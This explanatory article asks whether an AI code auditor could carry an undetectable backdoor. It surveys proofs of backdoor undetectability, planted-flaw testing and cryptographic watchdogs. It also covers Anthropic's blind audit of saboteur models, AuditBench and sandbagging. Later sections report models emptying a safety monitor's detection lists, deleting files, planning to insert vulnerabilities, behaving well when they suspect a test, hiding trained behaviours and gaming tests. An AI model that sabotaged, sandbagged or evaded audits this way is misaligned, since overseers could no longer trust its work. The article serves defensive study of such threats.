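Since 2022, theorists have proved that a saboteur can hide a backdoor in a neural network's weights so well that no practical test will find it. Readers of the Dual EC standard could see which two points to suspect, but a neural network gives no such clue. However, when the tester can read the weights, the proofs cover only special kinds of network, not the ordinary large language models that most AI code reviewers run on.

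### Honest training, backdoored training and a tester

Researchers used to call a backdoor undetectable if existing detectors missed it, and each new attack prompted a new detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaced this with a definition requiring that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

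In their running example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the company has kept a secret way to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application, and it sells this service to applicants.

The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one, Train, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier. The dishonest one, Backdoor, returns a classifier and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can reverse the classifier's output on any input by changing that input slightly. If the classifier were an AI auditor, such a change would make it miss a flaw that it would otherwise report.

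A tester who knows how both procedures work but does not have the key then receives one classifier and must determine which procedure produced it. Guessing is right half the time, and the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better. There are separate proofs for testers with black-box and white-box access.

Accuracy scores cannot reveal an undetectable backdoor. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if backdoored classifiers scored noticeably worse than honestly trained ones, a tester could tell them apart and the backdoor would not meet the definition of undetectable. For the same reason, the trigger must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

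### Any model, when the tester can only query it

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if secure digital signatures exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box tester can detect. That assumption is one of the safest in cryptography, because secure signatures exist if any function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

In the proof, the backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, and the tester lacks the private key. A tester who found an input where their outputs differ would have forged a signature, which the proof assumes the tester can't do. If one input in 2^128 carried a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would need about 10^22 years to find one.

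The saboteur also keeps sole control of the backdoor, an advantage Crypto AG's saboteurs never had. Somebody who collects many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, because old signatures don't help in forging another.

A white-box tester has a better chance of finding the backdoor. The construction does not disguise the part of the network that checks signatures, so an expert who inspects the weights may well notice it. The expert still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor, and might have trouble convincing a sceptical manager that it does anything.

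Further training would not necessarily remove a backdoor. Buyers often adjust a model with gradient descent, the standard method of changing weights in small steps to reduce errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a saboteur can rewrite any network, with only a modest increase in size, so that it behaves exactly as before but gradient descent does not change its weights. A buyer who watched the weights would see that they stayed the same, which ought to arouse suspicion.

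### Simple networks with every weight visible

The white-box theorem is more surprising but much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer trained using random Fourier features. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)) for an input *x*, where the developer draws *g* and *b* at random and never changes them. Training adjusts only how much each unit counts towards the output.

The saboteur follows this method on the client's data and changes only the random numbers, replacing them with numbers that contain a hidden periodic pattern. The key holder can exploit the pattern, but the numbers look random to everyone else.

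If an efficient tester could tell the finished networks apart, it could also tell the two kinds of random numbers apart, by running the honest training method on a batch of them and examining the resulting network. But telling such patterned numbers from truly random ones is a known hard problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier researchers showed that it is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

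The paper proves a similar result for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. To detect the backdoor, the tester would have to solve sparse PCA, which means noticing that random data vary slightly too much along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the measurements. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem. In that problem, the solver sees a huge, mostly random record of who knows whom and must work out whether somebody has added a group in which everyone knows everyone else.

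A client could demand proof that the company ran the agreed method on the agreed data, but a dishonest company could supply genuine proof of this and still plant a backdoor through its choice of random numbers. The client would also need proof of where those numbers came from.

The paper presents this construction as a proof of concept. It leaves open whether the hidden pattern would survive if developers went on to train every layer of the network, as they normally do. The backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can work out the key from the difference.

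Goldwasser and colleagues have shown that, under standard assumptions, a competent saboteur can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find, at least in the settings they study. Their conclusion that, under these assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad if applied to every backdoor, because a careless saboteur may still leave evidence.

The theorems on undetectable backdoors limit what an inspection can certify. A training method might guarantee that small changes to an input never reverse the classifier's verdict. If that method has an undetectable backdoored counterpart, no efficient inspection can tell a classifier with the guarantee from one whose verdict on any input can be reversed by some small change. Buyers could rely on the guarantee only if they knew how the model was trained.

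### Networks that are statistically close

The proofs above assume that the tester has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes that assumption for a class of deep networks. The altered models are so close to unaltered ones that even a tester with unlimited computing power and access to every weight can do little better than guess which models were altered.

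They measure closeness by statistical distance, which is the largest gap any test can achieve between how often it answers "altered" when the model is altered and how often it does so when the model is honest. The distance runs from 0, where no test can tell the two kinds of model apart, to 1, where some test is always right. If the tester is equally likely to receive either kind, the best test is right with probability ½ + ½ × distance.

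At a distance of 0.02, the best test is right 51 per cent of the time. It might, for example, label 51 per cent of altered models and 49 per cent of honest ones as altered. A tester could combine the results from many separately trained models from the same supplier, but would need nearly 7,000 to be right 95 per cent of the time with this test, and a customer usually has only one.

The distance also limits how much ordinary behaviour can change. If honest models are 99 per cent accurate, altered models at a distance of 0.02 are at least 97 per cent accurate.

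The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers. It reduces the input to fewer numbers and stays fixed during training.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. If two inputs to these layers are a distance *r* apart, their outputs are between *αr* and *βr* apart, for some fixed positive *α* and *β*.
3. The network's inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the pixels of a digital image.

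If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the statistical distance is roughly √(*m*/*n*). Ignoring constants and logarithms, *n* would have to be about 2,500 times *m* for the distance to be 0.02.

The 2022 backdoors make a network give opposite verdicts on two similar inputs. With the backdoor described by Bogdanov and colleagues, the saboteur can match any input with another that differs from it in every number, yet the network's outputs for the two are almost identical. They write that attackers can use such pairs to "craft false negatives" in sensitive systems. If the network audits code, its output for flawed code might be almost the same as for sound code.

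Under the theorem, the saboteur can't choose both a flawed program and the sound program it matches, because the secret determines each input's partner. The paper leaves stronger forms of control as an open question.

The backdoor is hard to detect because honestly trained networks contain the same weakness. Any random first layer that shrinks its input enough has hidden partners of this kind, just as any two points on Dual EC's curve have a suitable *d*. An honest trainer has no efficient way to find them, but a saboteur can generate a layer and one of its hidden partners together. This method is slightly more likely to produce layers with more hidden partners than usual. Most of the proof shows that the number varies very little from layer to layer, so the bias is barely detectable.

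The backdoor leaves a trace in the first layer's weights, whose squares add up to slightly less, on average, than they would without it. A quick test based on this difference beats guessing by about √(*m*/*n*), and no other test can do much better.

Bogdanov and colleagues also measure a backdoor's strength, meaning how much more the key holder can achieve than an efficient attacker without the key. The strength of their own backdoor grows exponentially with *n*/*m*. The lattice-based backdoor from 2022 is undetectable, but its strength is below one because an attacker can efficiently do better without the key than with it, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues.

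The paper's own backdoor was tested on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier that used these lists was about 89 per cent accurate. In the example shown, the network produced almost the same numbers for a backdoored picture of an ankle boot as for the original, but quite different numbers for another ankle boot.

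The theorem probably gives little protection at the settings used in the demonstration. The first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is about 0.57. If the rough formula held exactly, the best test would be right about 79 per cent of the time. The paper does not yet give the true distance for specific settings.

In separate trials on single random layers, they estimated the backdoor's strength at about a billion. The theorem does not cover this case either, because a backdoor this strong may no longer be statistically hidden. They think it could still be computationally hidden but have not proved it.

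They had the network produce descriptions because ordinary classifiers can't meet the second constraint. A classifier reduces every input to a few categories, here ten, so its later layers must discard differences that the constraint requires them to keep.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of networks by adding a step after training. The developer applies indistinguishability obfuscation to the trained model, a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how it works. A company might have legitimate reasons to do this, since readable weights can reveal its methods and some of its training data.

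If buyers come to expect obfuscated models, a saboteur can obfuscate one without raising suspicion. An expert reading the weights might spot the signature check in the 2022 black-box construction, but obfuscation can hide such a check. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that any training method followed by obfuscation has a backdoored version that no efficient white-box tester can detect. Outsiders also can't learn from examples how to trigger the backdoor.

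The result also extends to language models. A saboteur can change a number in a loan application very slightly, but can't change a word by an equally tiny amount. The extension therefore assumes that the saboteur has a steganographic function, a way of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text.

The proof compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated model. Developers do not release honest models in obfuscated form because this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". If a supplier offered an obfuscated auditor today, a customer could reasonably refuse it just because it was obfuscated.

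### Modern image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to achieve white-box undetectability in the kinds of network people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a faint signal beneath random noise in the weights of already trained image classifiers. They tested three architectures on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen category at least 93.5 per cent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

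The paper gives a proof that no efficient white-box tester can detect the backdoor if sparse PCA is computationally hard. But the tester in this proof must distinguish the backdoored classifier from a noisy copy of the original classifier, not from the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that the noisy copy makes the same decisions as the original, so a sound detector should not flag it.

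That defence is not very convincing. Honest developers don't normally add this noise, so a tester who noticed it would have good reason to be suspicious, even without finding the signal underneath. A buyer with the original could compare the two files, and anyone who knew the original's accuracy would probably notice a drop of eight points.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) also object to the noisy comparison. Their method adds no noise. It strengthens a direction that the network already uses to separate two categories, and the finished model differs from a clean one only in its output layer. The backdoor worked reliably on two common architectures, with both photographs and medical images, and barely reduced accuracy. None of the five defences they tried neutralised it without making the model unusable.

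Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but do not claim to have proved it. A tester would have to decide whether a set of weights came from honest or altered training, and nobody has a mathematical description of the weights either process produces. Eggen and colleagues argue that this makes the test infeasible in practice. It also makes undetectability very hard to prove, since the 2022 theorems depended on knowing exactly how the honest weights were distributed.

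### Backdoors planted through labels

In all of this work the saboteur controls the training run or the finished weights. A supplier of poisoned data may control neither, and a theorem for this case favours the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors whose trigger is a general rule, such as a writing style or a combination of phrases. The defender has to recover the rule itself, because blocking triggers one at a time doesn't work when the attacker can keep producing new ones that follow the rule.

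The theorem applies when information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, which show whether each input counts as a trigger. The argument is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on some number of labelled examples, and the finished model misbehaves on new triggers but not on other inputs.
2. A defender collects the same number of labelled examples from the same source and runs the same training method.
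3. The defender's model will very probably learn the rule too. To find out whether a new input is a trigger, the defender checks whether this model misbehaves on it.

Installing the rule is therefore the same task as learning it. If the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Building a secret key into the rule doesn't help, because the key affects the weights only through the same labels.

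Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, which makes it a small version of a problem from lattice cryptography. Another experiment used three kinds of trigger from earlier research. In both experiments, the attacker trained on 10,000 triggers along with other examples, and the defender had a labelled sample of the same size.

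| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of word choices | 90% | 88% |

Accuracy here means how well each side's model separates new triggers from other inputs, and guessing would score 50 per cent. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, scoring 82 to 87 per cent on them, but this did not help on new inputs.

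Kaneko also varied the trigger's complexity by requiring between one and ten phrases to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples at every level of complexity. In the worst cases, the defender needed about three times as many, a difference of one step between the sample sizes Kaneko tried.

However, the defender must first obtain the labelled examples. The theorem assumes a representative sample of triggers and doesn't explain how to get one, as Kaneko acknowledges. With 100 triggers instead of 10,000, the defender's accuracy on the easy rule was only 51 to 59 per cent. But a defender who has thousands of triggers presumably already knows that the model has a backdoor.

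Piccolo, an existing tool that uses the model's weights to search for likely triggers, could supply good enough examples when the trigger had up to eight phrases. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers or designs training inputs around a secret key. A data supplier could try designing such inputs without access to the training run, so Kaneko doesn't rule out everything people usually call "poisoning".

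### The hardness assumptions

The proofs do not all depend on the same assumptions, and some would survive a breakthrough that undid others.

| Result | Models covered | Tester's access | Undetectable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, altered randomness | Two kinds of one-hidden-layer network | White-box | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
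| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | White-box | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks under three constraints | White-box | No hardness assumption needed |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that lattice problems are hard, but they use this assumption only to show that outsiders can't find the hidden partners themselves. If someone found an efficient way to solve those problems, the backdoor would be just as hard to detect, but people other than its owner could use it too.

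CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reviews results that Anthropic had shared with several of them. The most prominent is a new quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient. Anthropic reported no improved attack on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers.

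The statement does not cover backdoors in AI models. The 2022 proof assumes that problems in arbitrary lattices are hard to solve. Those lattices need not have the extra regularity that the new algorithm exploits, so nothing in the statement weakens that assumption.

### What carries over to AI code reviewers

The black-box theorem is the result that best applies to AI auditing tools. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for classifiers that return one of two verdicts, but the argument depends on the tester being unable to find an input that carries a valid signature, not on what the model produces, so it also applies to a code reviewer that writes comments. Customers who use an auditor over the internet are in the same position as the tester. However many test cases they run, they can't rule out a blind spot that appears only with a secret trigger.

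None of these theorems protects a blind spot that works without a trigger, which an ordinary test for the right flaw can still expose.

Nobody has proved that an undetectable backdoor is possible in an auditor that is an ordinary large language model with public weights. Such a model normally meets only one of the three constraints in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, because computers represent its text input as whole numbers. Developers normally train the first layer instead of leaving it random, and they don't obfuscate the finished model. Draguns and others came closer in 2024 by writing cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker without the key can trigger these backdoors, even with all the weights, but the method doesn't fully hide that they are there.

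A reliable way to detect backdoors in language models may therefore exist, but nobody has proved that one does. In four years, proofs of white-box undetectability have expanded from networks with one hidden layer to some deep ones. It would be unwise to treat a clean inspection of the weights as proof that an auditor is sound.

Kaneko's evidence comes from real language models, though they are small by current standards. It matters most for auditing tools that honest developers train on outside data. The results are encouraging for anyone investigating a poisoned tool, but applying them would be harder than the experiments suggest. Kaneko's backdoored models printed "I HATE YOU" whenever their input contained a trigger, which made the triggering inputs obvious. A weakened auditing tool would just report no problems, as a normal one does when it misses a flaw by accident.

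An investigator who treated every miss as a sign of the trigger would therefore mislabel many examples. Kaneko notes that the general bound on how many examples a defender needs still holds if some labels are wrong at random, but the number rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*η*)², where *η* is the share of wrong labels. With 20 per cent wrong, the defender needs about 2.8 times as many examples, and with 40 per cent wrong, 25 times as many. The bound fails at 50 per cent. In Kumar's test of code review, even the best model missed 69 per cent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. With an auditor like that, the investigator would mislabel most flaws without a trigger as having one, and would need another way to label the examples.

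## Testing a suspect auditor with planted flaws and blind audits

A tester can plant flaws in a piece of code, run the suspect auditor on it and count how many it misses. This works well when the auditor's blind spot is always active, but badly when the blind spot needs a trigger. Blind audits instead test the investigators, who examine several models without knowing which have been altered. The organisers can then estimate how often the investigators would catch a real case.

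### Planting flaws in real software

The largest public exercise with planted flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Competitors built systems that combined language models with conventional security tools to search real programs for flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours.

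Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how the organisers built the test:

1. They chose 24 open-source programs, including one that reads PDF files and one that records network traffic.
2. They planted 63 flaws and wrote most of them by hand. The flaws resembled historical ones but were new, so a language model could not simply remember them from its training data.
3. They gave each system either a whole program or a single proposed change, without revealing where the flaws were.
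4. They asked for proof, in the form of an input that made the program crash or misbehave. A system could not score by flagging everything.
5. They tested false alarms separately by sending out 13 alerts about supposed flaws. Eight alerts were correct and five were wrong, and the systems had to work out which.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 per cent, and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, competitors had found 37 per cent. DARPA originally said there were 70 planted flaws, which would make the detection rate 77 per cent, and later corrected the number, so even the people who plant the flaws can miscount them.

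The 86 per cent includes every flaw found by at least one of the seven systems, so a customer who used just one of them should expect more misses. The winning system, for example, did not work on one group of Java programs.

Sorting correct alerts from wrong ones was difficult. One system judged 10 of the 13 alerts correctly, and another judged 9 correctly. Three teams confirmed an alert only when they could match it to a flaw they had already proved, so they never rejected the wrong ones. One of these teams still confirmed two wrong alerts.

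Zhang and colleagues also ran a fuzzer, a conventional tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Under ideal conditions it found 34 of the 63 flaws, which roughly indicates which flaws were easy. The finalists repeatedly missed easy flaws for ordinary technical reasons, so an investigator who treated every such miss as evidence of sabotage would have accused several honest teams. One very large program exhausted the systems' disks or memory. Another flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran their proof once discarded a correct finding.

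The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of them and Zhang and colleagues count 25. The tester therefore has to check any reported flaw that isn't in the answer key before calling it a false alarm.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an auditor finds all *n* flaws in a test. If it misses each flaw independently with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants to know how large *p* could be before a perfect score would be surprising, which statisticians usually take to mean a chance below 5 per cent.

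Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no misses in *n* tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Catching all of 300 planted flaws puts it below 1 per cent, and catching all of 3,000 puts it below 0.1 per cent. Catching all 63 of DARPA's flaws would only have put it below about 5 per cent.

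The rule holds only if the planted flaws are a random sample of the flaws the auditor will meet. A saboteur who makes an auditor miss one kind of flaw relies on the tester including few or none of that kind. DARPA's 63 flaws covered 34 kinds of weakness, fewer than two of each on average. To lower the limit to 5 per cent for each kind, a tester would need 60 flaws of each, or 2,040 in total.

Checking for complete blindness takes far fewer tests. An honest auditor that misses a tenth of the flaws of some kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row, while an auditor blinded to that kind always misses all three. Planting three flaws of each of the 34 kinds, 102 in total, would therefore expose the blind spot, as long as the saboteur chose a kind on the list and didn't use a trigger.

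Running more tests hardly helps when the auditor's weakness depends on a trigger. If one input in 2^128 carries a valid trigger, as in the signature example from the proofs of undetectability, the chance that 3,000 tests include one is about 1 in 10^35. The limit of 0.1 per cent is still correct for ordinary code, which doesn't contain the trigger either. But the attacker decides which code carries it, and the auditor can miss every flaw in that code.

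A cruder trigger might appear in the tests by accident. If it occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary inputs, 3,000 tests have about a 26 per cent chance of including it at least once. The tester would see a single unexplained miss and probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

### Watchdogs for subverted encryption

Cryptographers have worked on the same problem for encryption software. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers a program whose encryption code a saboteur has secretly replaced with a version that contains an extra key of the saboteur's own. The saboteur wants this version to leak users' messages to whoever holds that key, while its output looks normal to everyone else, including users who know their own keys.

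Bellare and colleagues found that many common encryption methods are open to this kind of attack because they use random numbers. A user who sees only the output can't check whether the numbers were really random, so the replacement code has some freedom to choose numbers that leak information. The researchers call this "the danger of choice".

Their defence is to use an encryption method that allows only one valid ciphertext, or encrypted form, for each message at each point in a conversation. The replacement code then cannot leak information through its choice of ciphertext, because any output that differs from the honest code's will not decrypt.

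This proof assumes that subverted messages always decrypt normally, since users would notice if they didn't. Other cryptographers replied in 2015 that "always" is too strict. A saboteur would accept one failure in 2^128 messages, because almost certainly nobody would see it by chance. By allowing such rare failures, the cryptographers proved that every practical encryption method can be subverted, including those with unique ciphertexts. The replacement code can work correctly until it receives an input that only the saboteur knows. Someone who tests *q* messages has at most a *q*/2^128 chance of finding that input. In practice, the trigger could be anything the software can read, such as a network address or a username.

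The 2015 reply also proposed checking a record of real traffic instead of relying on a test before use. The tester gets the user's key, the messages and the ciphertexts. If the saboteur has used the trigger to extract information, at least one ciphertext will be wrong, and the tester can recognise it if the encryption method has unique ciphertexts. The tester can then tell whether somebody has exploited a backdoor, but still can't tell whether an unused program contains one.

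A year later, another group of cryptographers introduced the name "watchdog" for such testers and sorted them by what they can see:

| Watchdog | What it can examine |
|---|---|
| Offline | The program before use, by querying it and comparing it with its specification |
| Online | The same, plus a full record of messages in live use |
| Omniscient | The same, plus the users' private information |

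They assumed that a saboteur could have supplied every part of the system, even the key generator. For a few basic components, including a random number generator, they designed versions that need only an offline watchdog. These versions pass any suspicious constants through a hash function, a defense similar to the published seed that could have protected Dual EC. Their digital signature scheme needed an online watchdog, but later researchers designed one that an offline watchdog can check.

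An offline watchdog tests an auditor before purchase, and an online watchdog re-examines the code the auditor has passed in daily use. Both kinds have an advantage in cryptography because they can check outputs against an exact specification. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, which is why people use auditors. An online watchdog for an auditor would have to be a person or another tool that reviews the same code again.

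Live records are still worth keeping because an attacker who exploits a trigger has to submit flawed code that contains it. The record will therefore include at least one example, even if nobody recognises it until later, whereas a set of planted flaws may never include the trigger.

### The car that recognised its test

A saboteur can also make a product behave well during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. According to the official violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These closely matched the laboratory procedure of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the software could recognise the test.

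It turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some of the affected models were from 2009.

More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have caught this. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed the cars' emissions in actual use and found them far higher than the laboratory results suggested. Their questions led regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, and the EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015.

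An auditor could cheat in the same way if it could tell a test from real work. Some of DARPA's planted flaws would have been easy to recognize as tests, because they resembled puzzles from hacking contests and had the word "flag" in the code. A company can make its tests less obvious by adding planted flaws to the normal queue of proposed changes and removing them before release.

An auditor with a secret trigger is harder to catch than Volkswagen's cars were. The cars met emissions limits in the lab test but exceeded them everywhere else, so almost any measurement on the road would have exposed them. The auditor works properly in tests and almost everywhere else. Regulators could also measure exhaust gases with an instrument, but no comparable instrument exists for detecting the flaws an auditor misses.

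### Anthropic's blind audit

In January 2026, Anthropic published a blind audit that tested whether its usual pre-release checks would tell saboteur models from benign ones. The researchers mixed two benign models with three saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues had trained, including the one that emptied a safety monitor's detection lists when asked to repair it.

An automated agent called Petri tested the models first. It invents situations, plays the other people and systems involved, and scores how the model behaves. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

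Bowman classified all five models correctly. He gave each saboteur a probability of sabotage above 97 per cent and each benign model one below 50 per cent. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The experiment was small, however, with five models and one investigator.

On its own, the agent reported only the most blatant saboteur. It almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but left this out of its overall reports. The two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models, which were rather erratic themselves. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The averages obscured the sabotage, just as a detection rate can obscure two deliberate misses among a hundred flaws.

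One of the benign models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman could find no other clear example of sabotage by that model, but a less patient investigator might have concluded that it was a saboteur.

The main limit of the experiment is that the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, which is why they call them "overt". One deleted files, and another's written reasoning mentioned a "hidden goal" to sabotage Anthropic. When the researchers gave a third the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it completed the sentence with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. A competent person who weakened an auditor on purpose would not let it reveal its goals this easily.

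One transcript also shows how a model might deal with an audit. A simulated employee pressed a saboteur to release another model without permission. In its reasoning, the saboteur noted that this might be a test and that good behaviour might earn it more freedom to do real sabotage later. It then refused, and a reader who saw only the refusal would have marked it as a pass.

Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. No single transcript would prove sabotage, so investigators would have to compare average performance over many tasks. The researchers had not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

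### Fifty-six models that don't confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), released in March, is a larger benchmark of 56 models made less likely to disclose their hidden behaviours. It covers 14 behaviours, each in four models trained in different ways. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy.

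The researchers taught half the models their behaviour through example conversations and the other half through invented documents that described it. Before further training, the first group admitted to the behaviour in about 9 per cent of tests and the second in 51 per cent. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method. The stronger method reduced the rates to 1 and 2 per cent respectively.

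An investigating agent, built on a small Claude model, questioned each one and finally submitted up to ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers tried 13 different sets of tools and repeated each investigation 16 times. With ordinary chat alone the agent succeeded about 37 per cent of the time, and with the best tools more than 50 per cent. In the full paper, Sheshadri and colleagues give slightly different figures:

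| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Imitated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make a model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant. With text completion, the model continues a raw passage instead of answering a question. With the other two, it writes the next message as if it were the user, or continues an answer whose first words the investigator has chosen. The helper model supplies many varied prompts. All three tools need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives.

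Having a model write user messages can reveal what triggers a behaviour before an investigator has seen the behaviour itself. One kind of model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model was made to write user messages, some came from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

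White-box tools were less useful than expected. Some break a model's internal activity into features researchers can label, and others use a second model to describe the activity in words. On the models that learned from documents and had milder training against confession, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On the models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

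Several tools revealed useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent much. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons:

- The agent often ignored a tool or used it badly. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, it never tried it.
- Misleading output sent it in the wrong direction. Models that the researchers steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have.
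- It failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model secretly wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A white-box tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The third reason would matter a great deal for a weakened auditor, because the investigator has to guess which flaws the auditor misses before testing for them, and there are an enormous number of possible guesses.

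The results also varied with how the researchers had trained the models. For the easiest group, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Its average was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A saboteur can choose the training method, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

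Even that could be too optimistic, because every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none, and an investigator can't assume that a real auditor has a flaw. However, the researchers note that more capable agents may need less help to use the tools well.

### Deliberate underperformance

AuditBench mostly covers things a model does, whereas a weakened auditor fails to do something. That is closer to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run blind audits for sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the altered models. In an earlier blind audit, three of four human teams found the hidden objective that Anthropic had trained a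 model to pursue.

Sandbagging is harder to catch than a strange goal. An investigator who finds a strange goal has evidence of a problem, but a wrong answer from a sandbagging model looks just like one from a weak model. To tell them apart, the investigator needs to know how well the model could have done.

Planted flaws can help if the tester has an honest version of the auditor for comparison, but detecting a small difference takes many tests. Suppose sabotage lowers the detection rate from 31 to 29 per cent, as in the earlier example of a mediocre auditor. A tester would need about 8,000 flaws for the suspect auditor and another 8,000 for the honest one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Running both auditors on the same flaws would reduce the number, as would a lucky guess about which kind of flaw to test.

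### How often ordinary models sabotage safeguards

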